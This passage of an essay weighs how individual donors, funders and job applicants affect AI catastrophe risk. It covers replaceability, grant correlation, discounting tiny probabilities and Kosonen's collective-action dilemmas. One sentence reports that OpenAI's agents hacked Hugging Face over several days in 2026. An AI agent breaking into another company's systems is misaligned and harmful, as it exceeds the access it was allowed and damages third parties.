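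The money itself may be the most obvious link. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter on a draft reported an estimate of 10% from Claude but would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that much of the wealth of major funders is in AI, including that of Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and Dustin Moskovitz, the co-founder of Facebook whose fortune supports Coefficient Giving. A crash could therefore cut off many grants at once. Another commenter thought this might matter less than it seems, since money for AI safety would be worth much less after such a crash. The crash would probably also slow the development of AI.

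The outcomes of AI safety grants are thus neither fully independent nor perfectly correlated. A funder that adds up its grantees' separate chances of success will overestimate its own chance of making a difference, unless at most one of the grants could succeed. Nobody has measured how correlated the outcomes are, so the size of the overestimate is unknown.

### A rescue with other dangers still ahead

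Averting one catastrophe doesn't secure the future. Gilson (2026) describes two that worry Jones. Someone might use AI to kill everyone, perhaps with an engineered virus, or a superintelligent AI might itself wipe out humanity. A project that prevents one may do nothing about the other, or about a nuclear war a century later.

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that estimates of the value of reducing a risk often leave out other dangers. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed that, without a biological catastrophe, humanity would continue for a million years with a population of 10 billion. They estimated the cost of saving a year of life, using three methods to estimate the biological risk. Thorstad recalculates the cost with other dangers included, and then again assuming that today's spending lowers the risk only in this century. The table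 gives results for two of the methods, in dollars per year of life.

| | Original estimate | Total risk of 20% a century | Total risk of 1% a century | 20%, effect lasts one century | 1%, effect lasts one century |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest biological risk | under $5 | $50 to $200 | about $0.50 or less | $250 to $1,000 | $13 to $50 |
| Much lower biological risk | $18 to $50 | $7,100 to $20,000 | $18 to $50 | $35,000 to $100,000 | $1,800 to $5,000 |

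Thorstad's benchmark is the best global health charities, which save a year of life for about $100. Biosecurity is still more cost-effective than that in some cells and much less so in others. It does worst when the total risk is high, because people who survive one danger will probably soon face another. High risk can therefore make preventing any one catastrophe less valuable, although people usually cite it as a reason to work on catastrophes.

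AI safety's 480-fold advantage over bednets in Kosonen's example shrinks for the same reason. The example assumes that humanity will last another 87,000 years, or 870 centuries. If other dangers bring a 1% risk of extinction in every later century, humanity can expect about 99 more centuries, and AI safety is 54 times better than bednets. If the risk is 20% a century, humanity can expect only four more centuries, and AI safety is about twice as good.

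Thorstad's third complaint is about population growth. *Summary*, a forum digest of the paper, reports that if each new planet takes 1,000 years to settle, one model of space settlement supports reducing existential risk only while the risk of extinction stays below about 0.145% a century. That limit is almost ten times stricter than the model's original one.

All of this affects how much the world gains if the organization succeeds, but not its chance of averting an AI catastrophe, which remains 1 in 100,000 in Kosonen's example.

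Defenders reply that existential risk, though high now, may soon fall to a very low level and stay there (the "time of perils" hypothesis). The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell argues that even a 1% credence in this hypothesis is enough to make the expected stakes very high. He is right in Kosonen's example, where a 1% chance that humanity survives for its full 87,000 years, with a risk of 20% a century otherwise, makes AI safety about seven times as good as bednets instead of twice as good. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* defends the case with a much larger future, which could hold 10^52 people. A comment on *Extinction risk and longtermism* similarly complains that academic critics don't take enough account of uncertainty about which model is correct.

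Thorstad replies in Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025) that nobody has justified the 1%. The hypothesis combines several strong claims, namely that the risk this century is perhaps 10% to 20%, that it will fall by a factor of 10,000 or more within a few centuries, and that it will stay low for a million years or longer. He argues that someone could as easily invent a "time of carols", in which everyone is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols, and assign 1% to that. Chappell replied that people reasonably start from different credences, and that Thorstad can't treat his own as the default. Another commenter pointed out that people want to avoid disasters and will work towards a safer world, while nobody wants the carols. That is a good reason to take the hypothesis more seriously than the parody, but it doesn't show that the hypothesis has a 1% chance of being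 true.

The small credence helps less if the funder has a discounting threshold. The probability that the billion dollars averts a catastrophe and that humanity then enters a long safe period is

0.00001 × 0.01 = 0.0000001, or 1 in 10 million.

If the threshold is 1 in a million, a funder who treats this as a separate possibility must ignore it. Reflective Altruism notes that, in general, each uncertain claim lowers the probability of the best outcomes, until even a collective effort can fall below a very low threshold. A funder could avoid this by asking only whether its money averts the catastrophe, without separating good futures from merely longer ones. Kosonen's worry that the possibilities can be divided up arbitrarily then applies to the funder as well as the small donor.

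### When safety work makes things worse

Open Philanthropy chose the Green Revolution and its other examples for the size of their effects, without judging whether the effects were good. It also recommended considering how much damage a project could do if it were misguided, and this risk is a real concern in AI safety.

A student commenting on *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?* thought that much past safety research had done harm by making AI easier to sell and so speeding up its development. To allow for this, the student suggested assuming a 90% chance that each doubling of effort lowers the risk by 10% and a 10% chance that it raises it by 10%. On those numbers, the average reduction is 8%, so the possibility of harm lowers the field's expected value by only a fifth.

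Another commenter quoted less encouraging numbers, from the default settings that Rethink Priorities, a research organization, uses for a small project on AI misalignment. The settings assume a 96.4% chance that the project has no effect and a 70% chance that any effect is good, which gives it about a 2.5% chance of helping and a 1.1% chance of doing harm. If the harm would be more than 2.3 times as large as the benefit, the project makes things worse on average.

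Anyone who uses a discounting threshold has to consider the chance of averting a catastrophe and the chance of causing one separately before subtracting. An organization with a 2% chance of averting a catastrophe and a 1.99% chance of causing one has a net chance of only 1 in 10,000, but neither possibility is negligible. Using a threshold can also lead someone to overlook harm. If a project has a 1 in 500,000 chance of averting a catastrophe and a 1 in 2 million chance of causing one, someone with a threshold of 1 in a million will count the first and ignore the second.

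The question is hardest for laboratories that study safety while building some of the world's most capable AI. Their supporters assume that rivals will build such systems anyway, so a careful laboratory that stayed out would delay them very little. By taking part, it can study problems that appear only in the most capable models, develop safeguards that rivals may copy, and advise governments from experience.

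Critics reply that the laboratory is one of the rivals. Its progress gives competitors a reason to hurry, its products attract investment, and its need for revenue makes stopping harder for it. The claim that others will build the technology anyway is also less convincing when several laboratories make it about one another.

Suppose the risk would be 10% without the laboratory. If the laboratory doesn't speed up the race, its safety work reduces the risk to 9%. If it does, the risk rises to 12% despite that work, because there is less time. The laboratory lowers the overall risk only if the probability that it speeds up the race is less than one in three. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate the two sides' disagreement about how much sooner dangerous systems arrive because of one more leading laboratory, and how much of its safety work would have happened elsewhere.

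The available evidence doesn't settle either question. METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, so a company founded for safety can push the technology forward quickly. But the finding doesn't show how fast rivals would have moved without Anthropic. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence, which limited one way its work could speed up its rivals' progress.

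Laboratories can also do harm directly. In 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, over several days. Stan reports that one of the two outside groups OpenAI brought in to investigate was Redwood, which relies on Coefficient Giving's money. A foundation that pays for such investigations is less likely than a laboratory to speed up the race, although what its grantees learn can make AI products more reliable and easier to sell.

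## How much does one person add by joining?

Suppose a laboratory employs 200 safety researchers, and their work lowers the risk of an AI catastrophe by 0.2 percentage points, or 1 in 500. (The laboratory and its numbers are invented.) Dividing by 200 gives each researcher an average share of

0.002 / 200 = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000.

An applicant deciding whether to accept a job offer from the laboratory needs to know their marginal chance of making a difference, which is how much higher the risk would be if they turned the offer down. This can differ from the average researcher's share, because the laboratory would probably hire the next candidate instead. If that candidate would achieve as much as an average researcher there, and the applicant 10% more, the applicant adds a tenth of an average share, or 1 in a million.

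Diminishing returns lower the figure again. If the laboratory has to quadruple its staff to double its effect, the 200th researcher adds only half the average, and the applicant's chance falls to 1 in 2 million. If the discounting threshold is 1 in a million, the laboratory's chance is well above it and the average share meets it, but the applicant's chance is below it.

### Would someone equally good take the job?

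The 10% is a guess, and advice on this point has changed. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on doing good with their careers, used to emphasize "replaceability". In its example, a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations saves fewer than 100 additional lives, because someone else would probably have filled the post and saved many of the same patients.

Some readers concluded that taking a job at a good organization achieves almost nothing. 80,000 Hours had sometimes encouraged this view by suggesting that a person's direct impact is typically near zero. In *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), it corrected this and apologized, worried that it had put people off valuable jobs, including jobs at 80,000 Hours. The surgeon argument shows that people add less than they appear to, but not how much less. The employer may find nobody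 else at the salary it offers, or the next candidate may be much weaker. Whoever would have taken the job can also do something else instead.

Even a modest chance of an unfilled post matters. Suppose there is a one in five chance that the laboratory would find nobody else. In that case the applicant adds their whole contribution, which is 110% of an average share, and otherwise only the extra 10%. Leaving diminishing returns aside, the applicant's chance is

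0.2 × 0.000011 + 0.8 × 0.000001 = 0.000003, or about 1 in 330,000.

The gap between candidates is harder to estimate. Robert Wiblin simulated applicants drawn from two distributions in *How replaceable are the top candidates in large hiring rounds?* (80,000 Hours, 2019). If ability is distributed like height, the gap between the best and second-best applicant shrinks as more people apply, and settles at about 0.3 standard deviations. If it is distributed more like income, with a few people far ahead of everyone else, the gap can grow because a larger pool is more likely to include someone exceptional, and the winner would then be harder to replace.

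Wiblin suspected that difficult, creative work such as research is closer to the second case, but he was very unsure. Employers misjudge candidates, and the gap shrank when he added these errors to the model. It may shrink further in real hiring rounds, because people who would be very bad at a job rarely apply and the most talented are often looking for something more senior.

When an organization hires ten people at once, the eleventh applicant replaces anyone who declines. The loss therefore depends on the rank of the person who declines, and applicants seldom know their rank. If the tenth declines, the organization loses little, because in the income-like model the gap between the tenth and eleventh applicants is only a twentieth of the gap between the first and second. If its favourite declines, it loses the whole difference between its best applicant and its eleventh.

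*Slot hiring vs bar hiring* contrasts employers who fill a set number of posts with those who hire everyone above a certain standard. Under the second policy, if an applicant turns down an offer, the team can end up one person smaller, so joining adds a whole researcher's work instead of a tenth of it. But someone who barely meets the standard still adds little on balance, because a well-run organization stops hiring when it has better uses for its resources, and it would have put that person's salary and their manager's time to almost equally good use. An extra person can even do harm. In the post's example, an advocacy group with a strong marketing team hires another marketer, who takes up so much of the chief executive's attention that research and fundraising suffer.

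People may also be tempted to use replaceability to excuse harmful work, on the grounds that someone else would do it anyway. Laboratories argue similarly when they say that rivals will build dangerous AI regardless. 80,000 Hours answers that even if replaceability halves the harm someone adds, half of a large harm is still large, and that most moral theories outside consequentialism forbid harming someone even if another person was about to do it. If a laboratory raises the risk of catastrophe, an engineer who is 10% better than the next candidate may raise it more than that candidate would.

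### What the other candidate does instead

A person's impact from taking a job also depends on what the runner-up does instead. 80,000 Hours' *Doing good together* criticizes "single-player" thinking, in which a person looks for the best thing to do while treating everyone else's behaviour as fixed. If Amy takes a job that Bob would otherwise have taken, her impact is the value of the work, minus the part that would have happened anyway, plus the value of what Bob does instead. People who turn down a job because someone else would take it often forget that taking it would free that person to do other work.

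Suppose the runner-up at the invented laboratory would join another safety team and achieve half an average share there. The applicant has a four in five chance of displacing this person, which adds 0.8 × 0.000005 = 0.000004 to the applicant's chance, raising it to 0.000007, or about 1 in 140,000.

This may be too optimistic. The runner-up could displace someone from the other team, who then displaces someone from a third. The field gains a researcher if the last person in the chain fills a post that would have stayed empty. If that person leaves the field instead, the gain is only the difference in ability between them and the new recruit. Applicants also have to subtract whatever they would have achieved elsewhere. If Amy would otherwise have taken the job that Bob now takes, the two have only swapped places, and the gain depends on who suits which job.

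For this reason, 80,000 Hours advises people to consider how a community could best divide its members among the available jobs. A good software engineer who is only average at running an office might still do more good in the office if this frees a colleague to earn and donate more in finance. The advice assumes that people respond to one another's choices, but 80,000 Hours admits that they do so only partly and that many useful swaps never happen.

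None of this requires the community to be an agent. In a talk also titled *Doing good together*, Greaves argues that some of the best ways of doing good need deliberate coordination, but that a theory with only individual agents can account for it. Bob's new job is one effect of Amy's decision, so she can count it towards her own marginal chance without borrowing a group's chance of success.

### One person short

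In a small team, the marginal chance of success from adding a member can be higher than the average chance per member, the reverse of the usual relation. *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism* (Côté and Steuwer 2022) describes a farmer who wants to move a lump of hardened magma that takes two people to lift. She achieves nothing alone. When her wife joins her, the lump moves, so the second worker seems to add everything, although neither is the better worker. An employer who judged the second worker by the first one's results would not hire her.

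Côté and Steuwer think charity evaluators make a similar mistake when they use past results to predict what the next dollar will do. The method works for bednets, since each net does about as much good whether a charity gives out a few or many, but it fails for campaigns against practices such as child marriage, which may achieve very little until enough families have changed their minds and then succeed quickly.

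Suppose one of the laboratory's projects would lower the risk by 0.01 percentage points, or 1 in 10,000, but needs ten people. Nine have agreed to join, and the laboratory can find only one more. By joining, that person lowers the risk by the full 1 in 10,000, ten times the average share. If only five had agreed and the laboratory could find only one more, that person would add nothing, because the project still couldn't go ahead.

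Applicants often don't know how many people a project needs. The philosopher Shelly Kagan considered a similar problem about buying chicken. If a shop orders T more chickens after every T purchases, each shopper has a 1 in T chance of triggering an order, so the expected effect of a purchase is one chicken, whatever T is. Similarly, if nine people have joined a project and the number needed is equally likely to be anything from 6 to 15, the next recruit has a 1 in 10 chance of completing the team. If a complete team has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, the recruit adds 1 in 100,000, which equals the average share.

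Mark Budolfson, also a philosopher, objected that people often know enough to tell that their own contribution is very unlikely to make a difference. In his example, a man sells between 14,000 and 16,000 T-shirts a month and will increase production only if he sells more than 18,000, so one more sale has almost no chance of affecting production. In *Consequentialism and Collective Action*, Hedden accepts this about the T-shirts but thinks it depends on unusually good information about both the threshold and other people's purchases. Knowing that a supply chain can absorb small changes isn't enough, because that slack means the thresholds are further apart but doesn't show where they are.

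Hedden's defence of Kagan relies on counting every probability, however small. As T grows, the expected effect stays the same, but the chance of having any effect shrinks and may fall below the level at which some people ignore it. Kagan's argument therefore offers those people little support.

Unlike shoppers, job applicants can ask how many people a project needs and who else might join, and a hiring manager usually knows. The answer will disappoint most applicants, since few would be the tenth member of a team that needs ten, but it can multiply the chance of making a difference for the one who would.

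### When a large funder would have paid anyway

Donors are replaceable too. In a 2019 chapter, Budolfson and Spears express the good done by an extra dollar as a product of three factors:

- how much good the charity's work does
- how much more work it does with a larger budget
- how much the donation increases its budget

A charity can score well on the first two while the third is zero. Suppose a billionaire has promised to bring a charity's budget up to $5 million. A $10,000 gift then reduces the billionaire's contribution by $10,000, and the charity does what it would have done anyway. Budolfson and Spears call this the hidden zero problem. In Kosonen's example, the donor's chance is 1 in 10 billion on the assumption that the gift increases the budget dollar for dollar.

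The usual reply is that the billionaire still has the $10,000 and can spend it on something else. *Despite billions of extra funding* argues that small donors can do roughly as much good per dollar as large ones, because their gifts free up large donors' money for other uses. A donation adviser describes the same process in *Stop asking “how good is this” to decide between donation opportunities*. The adviser's team will make sure that a clearly excellent project gets its money with or without any particular donor. Gifts to different recommended projects therefore do about the same amount of good, which is whatever the team's last dollar achieves.

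The adviser estimates that gifts to nonprofits improve the future by 1% for every $3 billion. If this means that the chance of avoiding catastrophe rises by one percentage point, a $10,000 gift raises that chance by 1 in 30 million. That is more than 300 times Kosonen's figure but far below a threshold of 1 in a million, which would take a gift of $300,000. The $3 billion figure is one team's judgement, and nobody can check it against results.

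The reply also assumes that the large funder has another good use for the money. Coefficient Giving tries to keep the value of the last dollar equal across its funds, so it should soon find a similar use for a dollar that a small donor frees up. This is less certain in AI safety, where the organization is limited more by staff time than by money. The freed dollar may go unspent until staff have time to grant it, and until then the small donor adds little.

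Some large funders deliberately leave part of a charity's needs for other donors to cover. GiveWell's *Donor coordination and the “giver’s dilemma”* explains the problem they are trying to avoid. If Alice and Bob would each pay for all of a charity's unmet needs, each has a reason to hide this and let the other pay. GiveWell wrote that the early Open Philanthropy would often decline to cover a charity's whole shortfall out of concern for other donors' incentives. 80,000 Hours suggests that interested donors share the cost in proportion to how much they give each year. Under either policy, a small gift can increase a charity's budget because the large funder has left part of the shortfall for others.

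Small donors are hardest to replace where the law limits how much each person can give. The adviser gives the example of American political candidates, who can take about $7,000 from each donor. Even a very rich funder can't replace a thousand people who each give the maximum.

### Who can decide for the organization?

People inside an organization differ greatly in what they control. The table compares four of them. The first two belong to the invented laboratory, the third is a grant officer at a foundation that also lowers the risk by 1 in 500, and the fourth could belong to either organization.

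| Person | Decision | What happens otherwise | Marginal chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | to accept a post | the next candidate takes it | 1 in 1 million |
| Employee | to stay for ten more years | the post is empty for a year, then the next candidate takes it | 1 in 500,000 |
| Grant officer | how to spend a twentieth of the budget | a colleague spends it 10% less well | 1 in 100,000 |
| Chief executive or main donor | to keep the organization going | it closes | 1 in 500 |

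The employee's chance is twice the applicant's only because a replacement takes time to find. An employee could have a much larger chance if they are the only person who understands an important system, or if they notice a dangerous mistake that everyone else has missed.

The grant officer's budget reduces the risk by 1 in 10,000, but most of that reduction would also happen if a colleague managed the budget. If the foundation has more money than its staff can spend, the budget might go unspent without the officer, so the officer's chance would be closer to the full 1 in 10,000. An officer who needs a colleague's approval can't count on either figure, since the colleague may refuse.

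The chief executive can claim the organization's whole chance of success only if nobody would undo the chief executive's decision. If there is a 90% probability that the board would appoint a successor and carry on, the chief executive's chance of making a difference by staying is a tenth of the organization's, or 1 in 5,000. Anthropic divides power among its directors, its founders and a trust, so probably no single person there can claim the company's whole chance. A donor who provides nearly all of a foundation's money comes closer to being able to claim the foundation's whole chance, unless someone else would replace the money.

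People who can decide for the whole organization, such as a chief executive, don't need to borrow its chance of success, because that chance is already nearly their own. But this holds only for decisions about the whole organization. When a chief executive considers hiring one more researcher, the relevant figure is how much that researcher would add to the organization's chance of success, perhaps 1 in 100,000. These calculations don't settle the moral question of whether ordinary members may also use the organization's full chance.

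### A few steps from the top

Thornley claims that most of his readers are about four acquaintances away from presidents and heads of AI companies, so someone who can't decide for an organization might instead persuade a person who can.

How well this works depends on the strength of each link. Suppose a message has to pass through four people, the last of whom is the chief executive in the table, and each has a one in ten chance of being persuaded. The message changes the decision with a probability of 1 in 10,000, and the sender's chance of averting a catastrophe is

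0.0001 × 0.002 = 0.0000002, or 1 in 5 million.

If each person has a one in a hundred chance of being persuaded, the overall chance of success is 1 in 50 billion. Someone who can speak to the chief executive directly, and has a one in ten chance of persuading them, has an overall chance of 1 in 5,000. Knowing the chief executive therefore gives a much better chance of success than going through a chain of acquaintances.

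Competition weakens the claim further. If 10 million people are within four steps of a president, and only one of them can tip a particular decision, their average chance of doing so is at most 1 in 10 million. Some of them will also be pushing for the opposite outcome.

A commenter on Thornley's post was more hopeful, saying that policymakers are fairly easy to reach and often already sceptical of large technology companies. In the commenter's experience, one conversation with a policymaker or their staff does far more than almost any other intervention. That may be true of a state legislator who rarely hears from anyone with technical knowledge. But getting a meeting is much easier than changing a decision, and the commenter doesn't estimate how often meetings change decisions.

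Thornley's claim is most convincing for people who expect to try many times. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* estimates that crossing a road once without looking carries about an 8 in a million risk of serious injury, and warns that almost any sensible precaution looks negligible if people divide it into small enough parts. Someone choosing a career in advocacy should likewise consider all the conversations it would involve. A hundred independent attempts, each with a 1 in 5 million chance of success, would give a total chance of about 1 in 50,000. Attempts to persuade the same few people with the same arguments would add up to less.

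## Can a group be right to take a gamble that each member should refuse?

People volunteer for election campaigns even though one volunteer almost never decides the result. *If elections aren’t a Pascal’s mugging, existential risk shouldn’t be either*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, estimates a volunteer's chance of swinging an American presidential election at between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million. Its author has never heard anyone reject campaigning just because the probability is low and the payoff is high. The author guesses that a talented person who devotes a career to averting a global catastrophe has a chance of success only ten to a hundred times smaller, and sees no point between the two probabilities at which people should stop trusting expected value.

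The post also objects to discounting thresholds in general. Suppose the threshold is 1 in a million and each volunteer has a 1 in 10 million chance of swinging the election. A volunteer who decides alone should then stay at home, but a hundred volunteers who decide together should go, because their combined chance is about 1 in 100,000. Each person gives up the same weekend for the same election in both cases, so the difference looks absurd. Any other threshold has the same problem, since a hundred people could together exceed it even when each person's chance falls just below it.

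A gradual cut-off doesn't help much either. *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, a forum post defending thresholds, credits Monton with a version in which chances count for less and less as they approach the threshold. This avoids a sudden jump in weight between two almost equal chances, but it still gives no weight to the lone volunteer's chance and some weight to the group's.

### Ignoring the state in which the gift matters

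Kosonen calls the small donor's version of state discounting "Baseline State Discounting" because it compares each option separately with a baseline of doing nothing. The donor calculates expected value only from the states that pass the threshold. The table shows this comparison for a $10,000 gift to AI safety.

| | Catastrophe whatever the donor does | Catastrophe unless the donor gives | No catastrophe whatever the donor does |
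|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | about 0.001 | 1 in 10 billion | about 0.999 |
| Give to AI safety | catastrophe | no catastrophe | no catastrophe |
| Do nothing | catastrophe | catastrophe | no catastrophe |

Without the middle column, the last two rows are identical. Kosonen assumes that a gift of bednets certainly saves lives, so the comparison for bednets needs only one column, and bednets are the better option.

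Kosonen's worry about how to divide the states applies to these columns. Some AI catastrophes would be worse than others, so if the donor sorts states by the value of their outcomes, the middle column splits into many. Someone could then ignore even a large chance of making a difference. Suppose someone has a 10% chance of averting a catastrophe, spread evenly over 1,000 scenarios that differ slightly in value. Each scenario has a probability of 1 in 10,000, so a person who ignores probabilities below 1 in 1,000 would ignore them all.

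Sorting by value can also favour the worse of two plans. In one of Kosonen's examples, humanity will last another billion years on Earth unless a space programme extends its future. Two programmes cost the same, and their results depend on which of four events happens.

| Event | Probability | Programme 1 | Programme 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3% | 2 billion years | 2 billion years |
| B | 1% | 5 billion years | 2 billion years |
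| C | 1% | 5 billion years | 5 billion years |
| D | 95% | 1 billion years | 1 billion years |

Programme 1 is better in event B and equal in the others, but the rule favours Programme 2 if the threshold is just above 2%. The rule then ignores the chance of giving humanity five billion years, which is 2% under Programme 1 and 1% under Programme 2. The remaining possibilities average 1.03 billion years under Programme 1 and 1.04 billion under Programme 2, because Programme 2 has a 4% chance of two billion years instead of 3%.

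Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, argues independently that ignoring improbable states always makes the answer depend on how one divides the states, and that this seriously damages a person's ability to choose rationally. Someone may still find a better rule for ignoring small chances of making a difference, but Kosonen's next objection would apply to that rule too.

### Fifty thousand crews and one asteroid

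An asteroid will almost certainly hit the Earth unless someone stops it. Suppose that 50,000 crews could each try at a small cost, that each has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting the asteroid, and that they all ignore chances below 1 in 1,000. A crew that launches alone has a 1 in 10,000 chance of saving the Earth, which is a tenth of the threshold. If other crews launch too, its chance is smaller still, because its own hit matters only if all the others miss. Every crew therefore stays at home and the asteroid hits. If they had all launched, the probability that every one of them missed would have been

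0.9999^50,000 ≈ 0.007,

so they would have saved the Earth with a probability of about 99.3%. Just eleven crews deciding together would have had a chance above the threshold.

Derek Parfit called a case an Each-We Dilemma if each person does better by a theory's standard but all of them together do worse by it. Selfish prisoners can end up in a similar position because each wants a shorter sentence for himself. But the crews all want the same thing and accept the same moral theory, so making them less selfish wouldn't help.

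Kosonen gives another version for people who ignore improbable outcomes instead of improbable states. Many asteroids are approaching, each with a tiny probability of hitting the Earth, and each crew can stop only one. Every crew ignores its own asteroid, so one almost certainly hits.

The usual answer to such problems appeals to expected benefits, as Kagan does in his argument about buying chicken. But the expected benefits are zero for anyone who treats their own chance of success as zero.

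Small risks of harm add up in the same way. In Kosonen's example of celebratory gunfire, someone fires into the air above a crowd that enjoys the spectacle. Suppose there are 5,000 people and the falling bullet has a 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting each of them. If each person ignores chances below 1 in 1,000, they would all welcome the shot, although the bullet has a 50% chance of hitting someone.

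### Counting other people's chances

Kosonen says that people who use a threshold need a principle called Collective Difference-Making to avoid Each-We Dilemmas. It requires a person to consider other people's choices and ask whether the collective has a non-negligible probability of making a difference.

Kosonen offers two readings of this. On the first, all the crews keep applying a threshold to their own chances but set it low enough to avoid the dilemma. On the second, they add up everyone's chances, and no crew ignores its own chance if the total is above the threshold. A crew would then reason as if it were going to make all 50,000 launches itself, one after another.

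These readings give different advice about other gambles. Suppose a member of one crew is offered a private bet with a 1 in 10,000 chance of an enormous prize, and nobody else faces anything similar. If the member has lowered their threshold because of the asteroid, they must now take the bet's chance seriously. If the crews add up their chances instead, the threshold for private bets stays at 1 in 1,000 and the member can ignore the prize.

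For AI safety, Kosonen uses the 1 in 100,000 chance for the whole $1 billion. *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities* gives the effective altruism movement as an example of a group with a non-negligible chance of averting an existential catastrophe. For some causes, however, even a group's chance can be tiny. On Kosonen's figures, a $10,000 gift has a 1 in 50 trillion chance of averting extinction from a pandemic and a 1 in 33,000 trillion chance of averting it from an asteroid. If the effect is proportional to the money, $1 billion has a 1 in 500 million chance against pandemics and a 1 in 330 billion chance against asteroids. A group would need to spend $500 billion on pandemics to reach a threshold of 1 in a million. For asteroids, it would need $330 trillion, which is more than the world economy produces in a year. Kosonen accepts that discounting may affect which risks people should work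 on.

Kosonen (2023) argues in *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future* that discounting tiny probabilities doesn't undermine longtermism. If Collective Difference-Making is plausible, donors should consider the group's chance of success, which is large enough not to be discounted. If it isn't, discounting leads to Each-We Dilemmas, which makes discounting implausible too.

The argument works for people who accept Collective Difference-Making, provided the group's chance of success can exceed their threshold for discounting small probabilities. For people who reject the principle, it works only if Each-We Dilemmas are a good enough reason to give up discounting. That is harder to establish, because Kosonen also concludes that everyone must give up some compelling principle of rationality because of paradoxes about tiny probabilities. Someone might therefore accept Each-We Dilemmas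 because the alternatives look worse. Someone who gives up discounting also needn't maximize expected value without limit. A commenter on *Summary* notes that a person might count very large stakes only up to some bound, which could weaken the case for longtermism in another way.

### Dropping the threshold or lowering it

If the crews dropped the threshold and maximized expected lives saved, they would all launch. With 8 billion lives at stake, even the last of the 50,000 crews would save about 5,400 people in expectation.

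Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022), in *On the desire to make a difference*, give a more general reason to expect such people to cooperate. They prove that if everyone maximizes expected value with the same values and credences, nobody has a reason to leave the best combined plan while the others follow it. People may still fail to find that plan. In one of their examples, two friends prefer curry to pizza but care most about eating together. They can't communicate, and each expects the other to go to the pizza restaurant, so they both go there. A phone call would have solved their problem, but it wouldn't persuade the crews to launch if they kept their threshold.

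However, dropping the threshold brings back fanaticism. In a dialogue at the start of Kosonen's thesis, Satan offers Pascal a bet on a biased coin. Heads would create an unimaginable number of happy planets, and tails would give everyone on Earth fifty years of agony, after which Satan would return with the same offer. The probability that the coin ever lands heads is almost zero. Pascal accepts because the expected value is enormous, and so do the inhabitants of every other planet that Satan visits. A single ruler of all those planets who maximized expected value would accept too. Without a threshold, the group and its members would make the same choice, but that choice could be terrible.

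Thresholds may also protect people from their own bad estimates. A reader of Kosonen's interview remembers believing as a child that accidentally breaking an atom would cause a nuclear explosion, and thinks they would have tried hard not to move if they hadn't ignored tiny probabilities. Rethink Priorities' *an epistemic defense of rounding down* defends treating some small probabilities as zero because of the evidence behind them.

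If we ignore a chance because the evidence for it is poor, the size of the group matters less than it seems. The chances of Kosonen's donor and funder rest on the same guesses about AI, so someone who ignores badly supported estimates should probably ignore both chances or neither. This would remove the conflict between the donor and the funder, but it wouldn't resolve the case of the crews, because they know their chances exactly.

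Another possibility is to keep a threshold but lower it for everyone. Suppose the crews decide in turn, knowing how many have already launched but not whether any has hit the asteroid. Each crew launches if the probability that it hits and all the earlier ones miss is at or above the threshold.

| Everyone's threshold | Crews that launch | Chance of stopping the asteroid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | none | almost 0% |
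| 1 in 20,000 | about 7,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 23,000 | 90% |
| 1 in 1 million | about 46,000 | 99% |

A threshold of 1 in a million works well here, but no single threshold works for every case. If 500 million crews each had a 1 in 100 million chance, they would have a 99.3% chance together, but none would launch at that threshold. Lowering the threshold for ever larger groups would eventually mean it no longer ruled out paying Pascal's mugger. Even Monton's threshold of 1 in 2 quadrillion is only five times the chance that Bostrom's Pascal gives the mugger. Kosonen adds that someone with a threshold just below 1 in 2 quadrillion must still prefer a 1 in 2 quadrillion chance of some enormous prize to any ordinary good they could have for certain. That seems hardly less fanatical than paying the mugger.

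### Wanting to be the one who makes the difference

The remaining option is to accept the difference. Perhaps a group with a 99.3% chance of success should act, each crew with a 1 in 10,000 chance should refuse, and neither is mistaken. Greaves and colleagues help to show the drawbacks of this view.

They distinguish between wanting the world to be better and wanting to be the one who improves it. In one example, Abdullah and Jacinta both see a drowning child, and there is room for only one rescuer. Abdullah would do it better, but Jacinta jumps in first because she wants to be the one who does good. In another, Jon learns of a landslide. If it is severe, he can save six people while 14 others die, and if it is mild, he can save two while one other dies. Jon hopes it is severe because he would then save more lives himself. People who simply cared about the child and the townspeople would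 have neither preference.

The problem gets worse when people are cautious about their own impact. Rio and Renzo can each choose a safe project, which is sure to save two lives but does a little harm, or a risky one, which saves either four lives or none. Their risky projects are linked so that exactly one will succeed. The table shows the total result, counting the harm from each safe project as a tenth of a life.

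| | Renzo chooses safe | Renzo chooses risky |
|---|---|---|
| Rio chooses safe | 3.8 lives | 1.9 or 5.9 lives |
| Rio chooses risky | 1.9 or 5.9 lives | 4 lives |

If both men dislike the risk of achieving nothing enough to accept the small harm, both choose the safe project. Together they save the equivalent of 3.8 lives, when they could have been certain of saving four. Greaves and colleagues conclude that such caution can't be pure benevolence, and note that ignoring tiny chances of making a difference leads to very similar problems. They don't say that wanting to make a difference is always wrong, since people may reasonably want their lives to be meaningful.

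A similar problem can arise for one person acting alone. Suppose that if Rio does nothing, a coin toss will leave the world with a value of 10 on heads and 0 on tails. One project adds 10 either way, so the final value is 20 or 10. Another adds nothing on heads and 22 on tails, so the final value is 10 or 22. The second project is better for the world because both projects give an even chance of 10, but the second gives an even chance of 22 instead of 20. But if Rio is cautious enough about his own impact, he will choose the first because it is certain to add 10.

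The commenter on *Summary* suggests a defence of the crew that doesn't depend on vanity. A crew might care only about how the world goes, compare the probabilities of good and bad outcomes under each of its options, and treat a difference of 1 in 10,000 as too small to matter. No crew can choose that all 50,000 crews launch, so the commenter doesn't see why someone who judges options by their effects on welfare should give weight to a probability that depends on that choice. The commenter also isn't persuaded by appeals to what would happen if everyone followed the same rule, since nobody gets to choose everyone else's rule.

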